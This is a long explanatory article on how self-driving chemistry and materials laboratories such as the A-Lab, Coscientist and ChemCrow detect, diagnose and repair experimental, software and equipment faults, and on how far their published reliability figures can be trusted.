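# Error handling and recovery in self-driving chemistry and materials laboratories

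## What a self-driving laboratory does and where a run can fail

A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which software uses the results of earlier experiments to choose the next one. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories to find better reaction conditions, liquid mixtures with a desired property, or solids that have been predicted by calculation but not yet made. Many laboratories have robots that repeat a fixed procedure, but King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts a laboratory as self-driving only when the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results form a closed feedback loop. He traces the design to Eve, a drug-screening robot that he and his colleagues described in 2015.

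Self-driving laboratories are appealing mostly because their software can pick which experiments are worth doing. Every extra setting multiplies the number of possible experiments, so nobody can test them all, as *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out in its review of laboratories that work on gels, polymers and similar materials. The software chooses an experiment, turns the choice into machine instructions, has the machines carry them out, measures the product, interprets the measurement and chooses again. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the software starts each round with a history h of everything tried so far, picks an action a from the set A(h) of experiments that are feasible given that history, and receives an observation o, which is added to the history before the next round.

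### One powder sample through the loop

The A-Lab makes inorganic solids such as oxides and phosphates by mixing powders and heating them. Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder's team built it at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and presented it in 2023. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) explains the team built it because computers have predicted hundreds of thousands of possibly useful materials, and finding out whether they can be made is slow.

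*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the route of a sample through a self-driving laboratory. The process starts with a target, the compound that the synthesis is meant to produce. One machine-learning model uses 33,343 published synthesis procedures to find a known material similar to the target and proposes the same starting powders, much as a chemist reasons by analogy. A second model proposes a temperature. The team averaged the proposed temperatures for the five best recipes for each target so that all five could share a furnace. This increases throughput but heats some recipes at a slightly less suitable temperature.

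At this stage the recipe still reads like a chemist's note, but machines need explicit quantities, device settings, tolerances and stopping rules, according to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026). The A-Lab's software works out details that a person would judge by eye, such as how much ethanol will give the mixed powders the right consistency for an automatic pipette.

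The hardware then carries out the run, using bottles of powder, vials and crucibles that people loaded before the campaign (a series of runs aimed at one goal). An automatic balance doses the powders into a plastic vial, and a centrifuge mixes them with ethanol and ten small zirconia balls for nine minutes. A pipette moves the slurry into a ceramic crucible, where it dries at 80 °C. A robot arm puts the crucible into one of four furnaces, along with up to seven other crucibles. The furnace heats slowly to 300 °C, then faster to the chosen temperature, holds that temperature for four hours and cools. Another arm takes the crucible to a shaker, which grinds the product. The arm then pours the powder through a steel mesh onto a holder, flattens it and places it in an X-ray diffractometer.

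X-ray diffraction (XRD) identifies solids by the spacing of their atoms. The atoms in a crystal lie in regular planes, and planes a distance d apart strongly reflect X-rays of wavelength λ only at angles θ for which nλ = 2d sin θ, where n is a whole number. In a powder, each phase, meaning a solid with one crystal structure, therefore produces its own set of peaks. A mixture produces several overlapping sets, and a glassy product produces hardly any sharp peaks. Two phases with nearly equal spacings produce nearly identical patterns, so a pattern can fit more than one answer.

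In the A-Lab, the scan takes eight minutes. A neural network compares the pattern with simulated patterns of known phases and of the target. The software runs 100 randomly thinned copies of the network, picks the phase they predict most often, and uses the share of copies that agree as its confidence. An automated Rietveld refinement, which fits a calculated pattern to the measured one, then checks the result. If the target makes up more than half of the product, the lab stops working on that target. Otherwise, the software moves to another recipe. Once the recipes from the literature run out, a different algorithm repeats a failed recipe 300 °C cooler to see which intermediate compounds form, then favours starting powders that should avoid the unhelpful intermediates.

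### How software chooses the next run

That last algorithm relies on the energies of solid-state reactions, so it would not work for a liquid shampoo. Bayesian optimisation is the general-purpose alternative. It fits a statistical model to all earlier results, and for every untried condition x the model gives a predicted outcome μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A second formula combines these into a score, often μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ is a constant. A small κ keeps the search near the best result so far, while a large one sends it to regions where the model is uncertain. The laboratory runs the condition with the highest score, adds the result and refits the model. Each result also changes the predictions for similar conditions, so the method needs few runs, but one false number can steer the search away from a whole region.

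*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a large language model acting as a controller. The model interprets a goal, breaks it into actions, calls tools such as a search engine or a robot, reads the results and revises the plan. The paper warns that a mistake in the text can carry over into a calculation and from there into a physical experiment.

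The two best-known examples in chemistry both use GPT-4. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, which searches the web and equipment manuals, writes code and drives a liquid-handling robot. Its main chemical test was a pair of well-known palladium-catalysed reactions that join carbon atoms. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, which gives GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools. The paper reports that ChemCrow planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three organocatalysts, small organic molecules that speed up reactions.

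Whether Coscientist counts as a self-driving laboratory is debatable. Boiko and colleagues tested whether it could use earlier yields to pick better conditions by having it choose from two published datasets. Every yield in them was already known, so no new reactions were run in that part of the loop.

La Agente Óptima, from the University of Toronto and partners, combines the two approaches by having a language-model agent set up and supervise a campaign while Bayesian optimisation proposes most of the runs. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, tested it on computational searches, on a robot that measures how droplets of a liquid mixture spread on a surface, and on a flow reactor for organic synthesis. They don't leave the choice of experiments to the language model alone, citing a study by Gupta and colleagues in which agents performed about as well after the researchers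 shuffled the measured outcomes at random. Such an agent chooses experiments based on what its model learned in training, so a laboratory could look self-driving even though its results had no effect on which experiments it ran next.

### Five places where a run can fail

The instructions can be invalid. Sometimes a machine refuses them because a command does not exist or a setting is out of range, which does little harm because nothing has happened yet. Instructions that run but describe the wrong experiment are worse. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a checking system for liquid-handling robots, treats these as a separate danger, in which the protocol passes every syntax check but violates the requirements of the test.

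A run can also fail because the equipment stops. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) staged three typical cases: a robot that halts halfway through moving a vial, a vial holder that is missing before the work starts, and a vial that the gripper drops. They blame designs that assume near-perfect automation, in which programmers hard-code an arm's movements and every object must be exactly where the program expects it. Equipment can also fail without stopping. For example, a pipette that draws up air instead of liquid will still finish its routine, and the robot's log will record the step as completed.

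A run can fail to produce its target even when every machine works, and this is normal in research. Szymanski and colleagues report that only 30% of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tried produced their target. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) classes such a run as a scientific negative result, distinct from operational failures such as a blocked line, provided that checks on the execution and the measurement support that reading. The distinction matters when choosing the next experiment, because a true negative should move the search elsewhere, while a blocked line gives no information about the chemistry.

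The measurement can be invalid, or the software can misread a valid one. In one of Coscientist's tests, the agent wrote code for a liquid-chromatography run on a caffeine standard, and Emerald Cloud Lab executed it successfully, but the result showed that the instrument had injected an air bubble with the sample. Boiko and colleagues cite this as a reason for automated quality control. Misreading is the more likely problem with XRD. The A-Lab's software reported that four targets had been made, but when its builders re-examined the patterns by hand, they could not distinguish those targets from other known phases.

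Finally, the conclusion can be wrong even if most of the runs behind it were sound. One cause is selecting the best result from noisy measurements. If a laboratory measures twenty equally good conditions once each, with normally distributed noise, the best reading will on average be almost two standard deviations above the true value. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore does not count the data used to select a winner as evidence for it, and requires fresh measurements against a criterion fixed in advance. The laboratory can also misidentify a compound, or report it as new when somebody made it decades ago.

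These failures are hard to sort because several of them look the same at the end of the loop. Suppose the powder sample's XRD pattern shows no target. The recipe may have specified the wrong mass of one powder, or the balance may have delivered too little of it. The reaction may have needed more than four hours. Or the target may be there, hidden under the peaks of something else. Only the third possibility is informative about the reaction, but the loop will take in the result in every case. *AEGIS* makes the same point about silent failures in general, which raise no error and leave corrupted data that compounds as the model learns from it and proposes further runs.

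### Which failures are most frequent

Chen and colleagues write that the most frequent failures involve constraint violations and brittle feasibility modelling. In their notation, the software uses an incorrect version of the set A(h), so it keeps proposing experiments that the laboratory cannot perform, such as mixtures that separate, liquids that gel too early or clog the dispenser, and settings outside an instrument's range. They add that even a laboratory with explicit limits can waste runs when an overconfident model repeatedly proposes conditions that look promising but fail in practice, and that drifting instruments and ageing reagents make these problems worse.

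This list is expert judgement. The review gives no counts to support it and cites no failure log. Its table of ten kinds of system records how each one handles constraints and whether anybody has demonstrated it, but not how often anything went wrong. Chen and colleagues also observe that much of the literature consists of platform demonstrations that are difficult to compare, and they ask for shared datasets that include failures, which suggests that the data for a real ranking did not exist when they wrote. Some of their examples are also specific to soft matter. Premature gelling, for instance, is of little concern in a laboratory that bakes powders. The list is credible as a list of things that happen, but its order is a guess, though probably an informed one.

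### What recovery consists of

Error recovery has four steps: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, correcting it, and checking that the correction worked. Most descriptions name the first three. Wu and colleagues want laboratories that "recognize, diagnose, and correct their own errors", and Li and colleagues write that an agent must detect a failure, find its source and retry. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot failures in chemical laboratories, scores models separately on detecting a failure, locating it, classifying it, judging its severity and planning a correction.

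The fourth act is easy to skip because the experiment can seem fixed once the machine is working again. Suppose a gripper drops a crucible of mixed powder on its way to the furnace. A sensor detects that the gripper is empty, a camera image shows the crucible lying on the bench, and an operator sets it back on its tray. The robot can now continue, but some powder may have spilled, dust may have got in, and if two crucibles fell, the operator may have swapped them. *AI for Science in Space* therefore says that evidence of useful recovery must show that the sample's identity, its freedom from contamination and the later measurements are still acceptable.

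Different parties can also perform the different acts in a single incident. During La Agente Óptima's droplet campaign, some measurements failed, and the experimentalist traced the fault to a backlight that had shifted slightly. Nobody had told the agent about the backlight, but it worked out from the results that its own way of recording failures was misleading the search. It proposed a new rule, which the operator approved. It would be fair to summarize the episode as "the system recovered from a measurement failure", but that would omit the experimentalist's role in finding the physical cause.

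## How Coscientist and ChemCrow repaired rejected code and procedures

Instructions are the easiest part of a run to repair, because software can often reject a bad command before any liquid moves. Coscientist and ChemCrow became the standard examples of such repairs in 2023. Each gave GPT-4 control of a chemistry robot and fed error messages back to the model, which then rewrote its code or its procedure. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer laboratories check instructions differently. People still cite the two papers as proof that an agent can correct itself, although the papers support a narrower claim.

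### Coscientist's design

Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes built Coscientist at Carnegie Mellon University around a GPT-4 instance called the Planner, which has four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to another language model, which searches the web and answers from the pages it finds. PYTHON runs code in an isolated container, so a faulty program cannot harm the user's computer. DOCUMENTATION looks up information in an equipment manual. EXPERIMENT sends a finished protocol to a robot or a cloud laboratory, or writes out a procedure for a person to follow.

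Boiko and colleagues designed Coscientist to return the output of every command, including Python errors, to the Planner as if a user had typed it. GPT-4 reads the error and writes its next command accordingly, without a separate error handler.

The manual look-up matters because GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) describe the look-up in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper by eight months. They used an OpenAI model to turn each of the 14 sections of the robot's programming manual into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the Planner asks a question, the software embeds the question too and returns the sections with the closest embeddings, up to 7,800 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).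 The manual's "Getting Started" page is in the Planner's instructions from the beginning.

### The wrong heater-shaker command

Coscientist had to run two palladium-catalysed test reactions, a Suzuki reaction and a Sonogashira reaction, on an OT-2, a pipetting robot made by Opentrons. One plate on the robot held stock solutions of phenylboronic acid, phenylacetylene, several aryl halides (ring-shaped molecules carrying a bromine, iodine or similar atom), two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. The reaction plate sat on a heater-shaker, which heats samples to 95 °C and shakes them at 200 to 3,000 revolutions per minute, according to Opentrons' *Heater-Shaker* page. Boiko and colleagues chose this module to make the task harder. It came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have learned the module's commands in training.

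The Planner first searched the web for the two reactions, their proportions and their conditions. In the preprint, it picked bromobenzene as the halide for the Suzuki reaction and iodobenzene for the Sonogashira. In some runs the Planner chose a more reactive iodide, and in others it chose bromobenzene because it is less toxic than the iodides. The *Nature* paper claims that the system made no chemistry mistakes, for example that it never chose phenylboronic acid for a Sonogashira reaction. That is a fair result, but the plate held few reagents, which limited the mistakes the system could make.

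The Planner then calculated the volumes and wrote a Python protocol for the robot, but the protocol addressed the heater-shaker by a name that does not exist. The preprint describes this as a wrong module name and the *Nature* paper as a wrong method name. Either error stops a Python program with a message about the unknown name, and Coscientist is designed to return such messages to the Planner. The Planner consulted the OT-2 manual, replaced the command and sent the protocol again, and it ran.

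This error was easy to repair because the program stopped at the faulty line, the manual contained the correct name, and rerunning the protocol would show at once whether the fix had worked. If GPT-4 had instead written a valid command with a temperature 40 degrees too low, the robot would have carried it out without returning an error, and the Planner would have had no reason to open the manual.

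People moved the plates by hand, although Boiko and colleagues state that nobody made decisions for the system. The team analysed the mixtures by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates the components and measures the masses of the molecules and their fragments. For the Suzuki reaction, a signal at 9.53 minutes matched that of a pure sample of biphenyl, the expected product. For the Sonogashira reaction, a signal at 12.92 minutes had the right molecular mass, and its fragments looked very similar to those of the reference compound.

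The match shows that both products formed but not how much of them, and Boiko and colleagues give no yield with it. The biphenyl signal also doesn't prove that the bromobenzene reacted in the Suzuki coupling, because palladium can make biphenyl by coupling two molecules of phenylboronic acid as a side reaction. The bromobenzene probably did react, since the Suzuki coupling is one of the most dependable reactions in organic chemistry. A different halide would have given a product that only the intended reaction could make.

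### Other errors in the Coscientist record

The preprint describes two more repairs, both from a calculation for a study of how the Suzuki reaction works. The Planner wrote code that relied on SymPy, an algebra package that was not installed in the container. After receiving the error, it rewrote the calculation in basic Python. The new code ran but returned nothing, because GPT-4 had written it for an interactive session, where Python displays a result automatically. In response to the empty output, the Planner added a print statement. This fix is slightly more impressive than the others because no error message pointed to the problem.

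Coscientist had more trouble with the colour test, in which it had to find out which of three wells held a red, a yellow and a blue liquid. It wrote a protocol that diluted a little of each liquid with water and then requested an absorption measurement. The resulting file contained 41 readings per well, from 350 to 750 nanometres. The Planner found the peaks at 530, 430 and 630 nanometres and correctly concluded that the liquids were red, yellow and blue, in that order. To do this, it had to infer each liquid's colour from the light it absorbed; a red liquid, for example, absorbs green light.

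The main text of the preprint presents this as a problem that the system solved. The log in the appendix shows that the message announcing the data also explained the file format and added a hint: "Think about how would different colors absorb first." The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the system required this guiding prompt. "Required" suggests that attempts without the hint went wrong, although the printed log contains only the attempt that included it. This was the only Coscientist task that depended on interpreting a physical measurement, and the only one in which a person supplied the key idea.

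Error messages do not guarantee a repair, either. When the team had language models choose reaction conditions from the published yield datasets, each model had to write its choice in JSON, a strict text format, and the software alerted it whenever the format was wrong. GPT-4 managed this, but GPT-3.5, the weaker model, failed so often that its results have very few data points. GPT-3.5 received the same kind of feedback that had helped GPT-4 fix the heater-shaker code, so those fixes owed a lot to GPT-4's own ability.

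In Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery*, Duffy (2023) wrote that an artificial intelligence had designed, planned and carried out a chemistry experiment for the first time. Duffy also wrote that Coscientist documents each step, making the work fully traceable and reproducible. The *Nature* paper describes the system more modestly, as a proof of concept that works "(semi-)autonomously". Boiko and colleagues published examples and a simpler version of the program, but citing safety, they withheld the full data, code and prompts until the United States regulates such systems. The journal's reviewers could use the web application, but other readers cannot trace the complete runs or count the errors.

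### How RoboRXN checked ChemCrow's procedures

In ChemCrow, GPT-4 works in a fixed cycle. It writes a thought, names a tool and supplies an input. The program then pauses text generation, runs the tool and adds the result to the text as an observation, and GPT-4 continues.

ChemCrow's most important tool for synthesis is ReactionExecute. It first uses IBM's RXN software to predict a route to the desired molecule and translate it into a sequence of machine actions. The software for RoboRXN, IBM's cloud-connected synthesis robot, then checks whether the robot could carry out that sequence. Bran and colleagues give "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action" as typical errors. A chemist usually has to fix these, but ChemCrow reads the validation data, edits the procedure, for instance by adding solvent, and resubmits it until it passes the check.

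ChemCrow's synthesis tool asks the user for permission before it launches a synthesis, so a person still approves each run. It returns its success message when the robot starts the procedure, hours before anybody could know whether the product exists. "Success" in ChemCrow's log therefore means that RoboRXN accepted and started the run.

ChemCrow used this route for its four syntheses, which were of the insect repellent DEET and three known thiourea organocatalysts named after Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. Bran and colleagues report that all four gave the expected compounds, but concede that a person with the same tools would probably have got the same result. The planning software and the robot already existed, and ChemCrow made it possible to operate them from a plain-language request.

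The appendix of *ChemCrow* (2023), the preprint of the same paper, contains the evidence for the products. It gives one measured mass for each of the four compounds and no yields. For DEET, the calculated mass-to-charge ratio is 192 and the measured one is 192.14, and the three catalysts match about as closely. All four samples were diluted and filtered before analysis, and the three catalysts were taken straight from the reaction mixture, without purification.

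A matching mass is decent evidence for simple products, but it cannot distinguish mirror images, which weigh the same. Takemoto's catalyst is one of two mirror-image molecules, and chemists value it because it steers reactions towards one mirror image of their product. The appendix names the starting diamine only as "trans", which describes either form, so the printed record doesn't show which catalyst the robot made. The appendix also lists 0.4 millilitres of a one-molar solution as 4 millimoles instead of 0.4, and the same tenfold error affects every reagent in two of the catalyst procedures. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since the volumes add up sensibly.

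The four syntheses were also easy tests because they used reactions that chemists regard as reliable. DEET forms from an amine and an acid chloride, and the three thiourea catalysts form from amines and the same isothiocyanate. A procedure for one of these reactions has a good chance of working once the robot can physically carry it out, so checking for solvent volume and valid actions catches most likely problems. A procedure for a more delicate reaction could pass the same checks and yield no product.

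ChemCrow also helped design a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at a particular wavelength. It cleaned a dataset of known chromophores, trained a random forest (a prediction method that averages many decision trees) and proposed a molecule that should absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. The chemists made the molecule in ordinary glassware, purified it and measured its absorption peak at 336 nanometres. Bran and colleagues describe this as approximately the desired property.

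The prediction was off by 33 nanometres, or about a third of an electronvolt. Whether that is close depends on how widely the candidates in the library vary, and the paper describes no comparison with a molecule picked at random. It also describes no second round in which the measured value went back into the model, so the agent had no chance to correct the one prediction in the study that a measurement clearly contradicted.

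### Chemists and a GPT-4 grader disagreed

Bran and colleagues also compared ChemCrow with plain GPT-4, which had no tools, on 14 tasks they had developed with expert chemists. Four chemists judged the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. The team showed the two answers to each task in random order and ran ChemCrow's through an extra summarising step, so that the chemists could not recognise its style. The team also had a separate GPT-4 instance, EvaluatorGPT, grade the same answers, telling it to act as a teacher marking students' work.

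The chemists preferred ChemCrow. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports human accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. EvaluatorGPT rated GPT-4 higher. The chemists also preferred GPT-4 on a few easy tasks, such as making DEET or paracetamol, which it could answer from memory.

For example, EvaluatorGPT misgraded two plans for making Takemoto's catalyst. ChemCrow proposed a one-step synthesis, which the chemists rated highly. GPT-4 proposed a six-step route that added and removed protecting groups unnecessarily and did not lead to the catalyst. EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4 the higher mark and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis".

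The human grades also have weaknesses, since the panel had only four people. The preprint mentions that some of GPT-4's answers needed "significant human interpretation" before anybody could grade them, because the chemical names did not match the reactions described. Whoever prepared the grading sheets had to decide what GPT-4 meant. But this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than four points, and a robot could not use a plan that needs that much interpretation.

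The disagreement matters for error repair because many newer systems use one language model to check another's work. Bran and colleagues concluded that a model that cannot answer a question also cannot reliably grade an answer to it. Such a model would have passed GPT-4's six-step route. RoboRXN's check was much cruder, but good writing could not affect its result because it depended on physical quantities such as the volume of solvent in a flask.

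ChemCrow also made errors that no check caught. The team asked it five times what happens when hydrogen reacts with a particular alkyne (a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond) over two different palladium catalysts. The prediction tool returned the right products every time. In two of the five runs, GPT-4 misread one product, an alkane with no double bond in its side chain, as a trans-alkene, which has one, and drew wrong conclusions about how the catalysts differ. No software raised an error, so nothing prompted the agent to correct its answer.

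### How many errors, how many repairs

Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes describe three repairs across the two versions of their paper: the heater-shaker command, the missing SymPy package and the missing print statement. They do not report how many errors Coscientist made in total, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Bran and colleagues give even less detail about ChemCrow. They report that four procedures ended up valid, but not how many errors were flagged in each one, how many rounds of editing it took, or whether the agent abandoned any others. The examples in both papers are probably not the least successful ones.

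Li and colleagues grade chemistry agents by the outermost feedback loop that an agent can close without a person. Agents at the first level assist people or follow fixed workflows, those at the second revise their work in response to computed feedback, those at the third respond to the results of physical experiments, and those at the fourth set their own research agenda. All the documented repairs in Coscientist and ChemCrow used feedback from software, which puts them at the second level, even though a robot was to run the final procedures. The colour test came closest to the third level, but the agent needed the hint to complete it.

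In these papers, procedures that passed the check mostly worked in the laboratory, but passing did not guarantee success. All four of ChemCrow's valid procedures gave a product with the right mass, and Coscientist's corrected protocol gave both expected products. The six reactions were of well-known types. Even if ChemCrow's four results all count as successes, a method that worked only half the time would have a one-in-sixteen chance of succeeding four times in a row.

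The Coscientist papers also describe problems that error messages would not catch. One was the air bubble in the caffeine measurement, since the code behind that run was valid. In the preprint, Coscientist planned a synthesis of the sweetener aspartame whose product lacked a methyl group, so a robot could have followed the plan perfectly and made the wrong compound. Boiko and colleagues expected that a suitable example procedure would correct the plan. The team also asked several language models to plan a synthesis of ibuprofen without web access, and all of them got it wrong. The researchers found these mistakes by reading the answers and scoring them from 1 to 5, since a written plan produces no error message.

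### Repairs in systems from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems check instructions earlier and against more information. Coscientist wrote its protocol first and opened the manual after the error. La Agente Óptima, which can run reactions on a low-cost flow-chemistry platform called RoboChem-Flex, first retrieves the platform's manual and a current description of its commands. Before writing a request, it compares the proposed conditions with the reactor's configuration, the analytical method and the limits that the platform currently reports. If an invalid request still gets through, either the optimisation software or the platform's own software rejects it. Because the agent queries the platform's software for the authoritative record of the machine's state and limits, an outdated memory like the one that caused Coscientist's error should cause less trouble, provided that the platform's information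 is correct.

Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, connected Anthropic's Claude models to EOS, a program that schedules the instruments in an automated laboratory, and tested the system in simulated laboratories. A scientist describes an experiment in plain language and the agent writes it as a graph of linked tasks. EOS then checks that every device exists, that no tasks depend on each other in a loop, and that settings have the right units and are within allowed ranges. It returns all the errors together so the agent can fix them in one pass, and this repeats until the protocol is valid or the agent runs out of steps. The agent may also ask the scientist up to ten questions, and a person must approve anything that changes the state of the laboratory.

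To test reliability, the team asked the agent 35 times to set up a campaign in which a simulated robot mixes four inks to match a target colour. In 33 cases, nobody had to change anything. Three further requests, run ten times each, brought the total to 65 trials with a 97% success rate, so all 30 of the extra trials must have worked. The trials cover only four requests. A protocol also counted as correct on the first attempt if no person had to edit it or ask again. Errors that the agent fixed itself therefore don't lower the 97%, which measures writing and repair together.

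In one of the two failures, the code for choosing the next experiment lacked an import statement, the same kind of error as Coscientist's SymPy problem. In the other, the protocol mixed the colours before the robot had fetched a beaker, which would have spilled ink on the bench if a physical robot had run it. EOS evidently had no rule to catch this mistake, which can occur even when every device in a protocol exists and every setting is within range.

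*LabCompiler* (2026) sets a harder test, in which the system must name the type of error in a flawed laboratory protocol and then repair the text. It uses two sets of protocols, one with errors that the researchers planted and one with errors that occurred naturally. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its model, LabCompiler named the right type 66.9% of the time, and its repairs scored 46.9 out of 100. The strongest plain language model scored only 2.0 percentage points lower on naming the error and 1.5 points lower on repairing it. Both of LabCompiler's scores rose when it could draw on lessons distilled from earlier corrections, up to 100 examples for each category of error.

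The score of 46.9 is a grade for quality, not the percentage of repairs that were right. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, assigned the grades. The EvaluatorGPT result is a reason to be wary of such grades, but experts also scored 30% of the responses to check whether the models agreed with them. GPT-5.5 is also much better at chemistry than GPT-4 was, so EvaluatorGPT's failure doesn't necessarily apply to it.

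The EOS and LabCompiler figures are not directly comparable, since one task is writing a new protocol and the other is finding a fault in someone else's. Still, the gap between them fits the pattern of 2023. An agent does well when software reports exactly what is wrong, but much worse when it has to notice for itself that a volume, an order of steps or a temperature makes no sense, even with a model from 2026.

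Counts from physical chemistry platforms are much harder to find. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review whose table includes systems from 2026, lists an agent that translated published procedures into a machine-readable chemical language, checked them by simulation and ran them on robots. This is ChemCrow's approach with a more thorough check, but the table entry doesn't give the number of procedures that needed correcting. The review also describes a 2026 project on self-correction, in which several cooperating agents turn plain-language requests into protocols for a liquid-handling robot. According to the review, the field's main question has moved from whether a language model can call a robot to whether a system can catch its errors before they reach an experiment.

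Other systems leave that job to people. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes refining protocols in simulation, notes that two prominent multi-agent systems, ChemAgents and LLM-RDF, depend on a person in the loop or on manual verification to ensure that a procedure is safe before it runs. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a similar reliance on people in catalyst research, where most studies with language models are still demonstrations on narrow tasks, with hand-picked tools and substantial human oversight. When a person reads every procedure before it runs, the final success rate partly reflects that person's corrections, and a paper would have to log them separately to show what the agent could do alone.

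Even a perfect checker of instructions would miss many faults. The review of organic synthesis lists several that a convincing procedure does nothing to prevent: a misplaced tube, a drifting sensor, a clogged line, an instrument out of service, and a reagent that varies from batch to batch.

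## Equipment faults in the A-Lab and who cleared them

Szymanski and colleagues compiled a reliability record for the A-Lab after it had processed 2,455 samples over about a year and a half. They reported an average exception rate of about 3.9%, where an exception is an event that interrupts an automated task before it finishes. The interrupted task then waited until a person dealt with the exception.

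### The arms and what they handle

Three robot arms move samples and labware within and between the A-Lab's preparation, heating and characterisation stations. A Mitsubishi arm uses air-driven grippers to move powder-dosing heads, plastic vials and crucibles inside the preparation station. A Universal Robots arm on a four-metre rail takes crucibles from there to the furnaces. A second Universal Robots arm, on a fixed platform, handles everything after heating, including the small holders that go into the X-ray diffractometer.

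Szymanski and colleagues give the arms' precision as 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres, so when an arm misses a crucible, the crucible is probably out of place. The alumina crucibles are strong but brittle, so the two Universal Robots arms have electric grippers with adjustable force.

The arms also have to share equipment. The Mitsubishi arm places finished samples on a carousel with four quadrants. When the rail arm needs to collect them, it requests control of the carousel, which turns the right quadrant towards it. The carousel stores many samples at once, so a queue can build up in front of the furnaces, and the heating station can keep working through it if the preparation station stops.

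### How AlabOS detects a fault and asks for help

The A-Lab's control program, AlabOS, runs 28 devices and keeps a database of where each sample is (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024, *AlabOS*). In the software's manual, a task is the smallest unit of operation and can take several samples (*Defining tasks*).

A heating task starts by reserving a furnace and the eight positions inside it. It then reserves the rail arm, loads the rack and releases the arm, but keeps the furnace. When the heating programme ends, the task reserves the arm again and unloads the rack. A task can send commands only to devices it has reserved, so two tasks cannot drive the same arm at once.

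Each task runs as a separate process and communicates only with AlabOS's central managers, so a fault in one station does not bring down the others. If the diffractometer stops responding, the furnaces keep heating and the Mitsubishi arm keeps weighing powder. But the A-Lab has four box furnaces and only one diffractometer, with one arm to feed it, and a paused task keeps whatever it has reserved. During a long stoppage at the diffractometer, heated samples would queue up.

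AlabOS detects a fault when a device, or the code that drives it, reports an error. For example, Fei and colleagues call it a hardware exception when an arm meets an unexpected object, and a software exception when driver code cannot communicate with the arm. If the programmers foresaw the problem, the task's handling routine either retries the step or messages an operator. If they did not, the whole task fails and a default routine alerts the operators, who remove the affected samples, reset the devices and restart the system for the remaining samples.

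The message appears on a web page and can also be sent by email or Slack. It contains an explanation and a list of options. The operator follows the instructions in the explanation and selects an option, which determines how the task continues. Fei and colleagues wanted the messages to be clear enough for someone who knows little about the laboratory to act on, so that users could share the maintenance work with developers.

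This system does not detect faults that raise no error, such as a pipette drawing up air. When an arm moves a crucible, the task updates the crucible's position in the database, so a crucible that tipped over unnoticed would still appear in the right place. The fault would not count towards the exception rate until a later step failed.

### The reliability record

Szymanski and colleagues sort the exceptions into mechanical ones, such as an arm failing to pick up or put down an object, and communication ones, such as the control computer failing to fetch data from the diffractometer. Mechanical exceptions made up 89% of the total, as might be expected in a laboratory that pours powder and moves brittle cups. Better networking could therefore have removed only about one exception in nine.

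Most exceptions had a "pre-defined exception recovery program", which gave step-by-step instructions that a person had to complete before the station resumed. A few had no such instructions, and the operator had to decide what to do. Broken crucibles were the main example, and the A-Lab lost about 0.5% of its samples to them, or roughly 12 of 2,455. The operator removed the remains and marked the sample as lost in the software, and the rest of the laboratory kept running.

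The exception rate generally fell as the number of samples grew. Szymanski and colleagues attribute this to a better understanding of what could go wrong, which they could then build into the automated error handling. That is plausible, but it is unclear whether there were fewer faults or only fewer that counted as exceptions. If a new routine successfully retries a failed grip, the arm has still missed the crucible once, so the rate drops only if such cases no longer count as exceptions. Replacing worn parts would also lower the rate, by preventing faults.

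### What the 3.9% is a percentage of

To estimate how smoothly the A-Lab's main campaign ran, a reader has to apply the 3.9% to its 353 recipes, each of which produced one sample, and the result depends on the denominator.

If 3.9% is the share of samples affected by an exception, that is about 14 of the campaign's 353 samples, or less than one a day over 17 days.

If 3.9% is instead the chance of an exception in each task, a sample could have one in any of the five tasks that Szymanski and colleagues name: dosing, heating, collecting the ground powder, diffraction and a final step that ends the run. Assuming that the tasks fail independently, about 18% of samples (1 − 0.961⁵) would have at least one exception, or about 64 of the 353.

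The faults were probably not quite independent. A chipped crucible might cause trouble in the furnace rack and again in the shaker, so fewer samples would account for the same number of exceptions. On the per-task reading, the number of affected samples could be anywhere from 14, if the same samples had all the faults, to about 69, if no sample had more than one. The true figure is probably closer to 69.

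The published evidence favours the per-task reading. The figure that accompanies the reliability note has a panel for each task, with bars showing that task's average exception rate over successive blocks of 400 samples. In the main paper, Szymanski and colleagues call the 3.9% an average "across all stations", which also suggests that they calculated rates for parts of the laboratory and averaged them. But neither the note nor the caption states the denominator, and a sentence that opens with 2,455 samples and ends with 3.9% can be read the other way.

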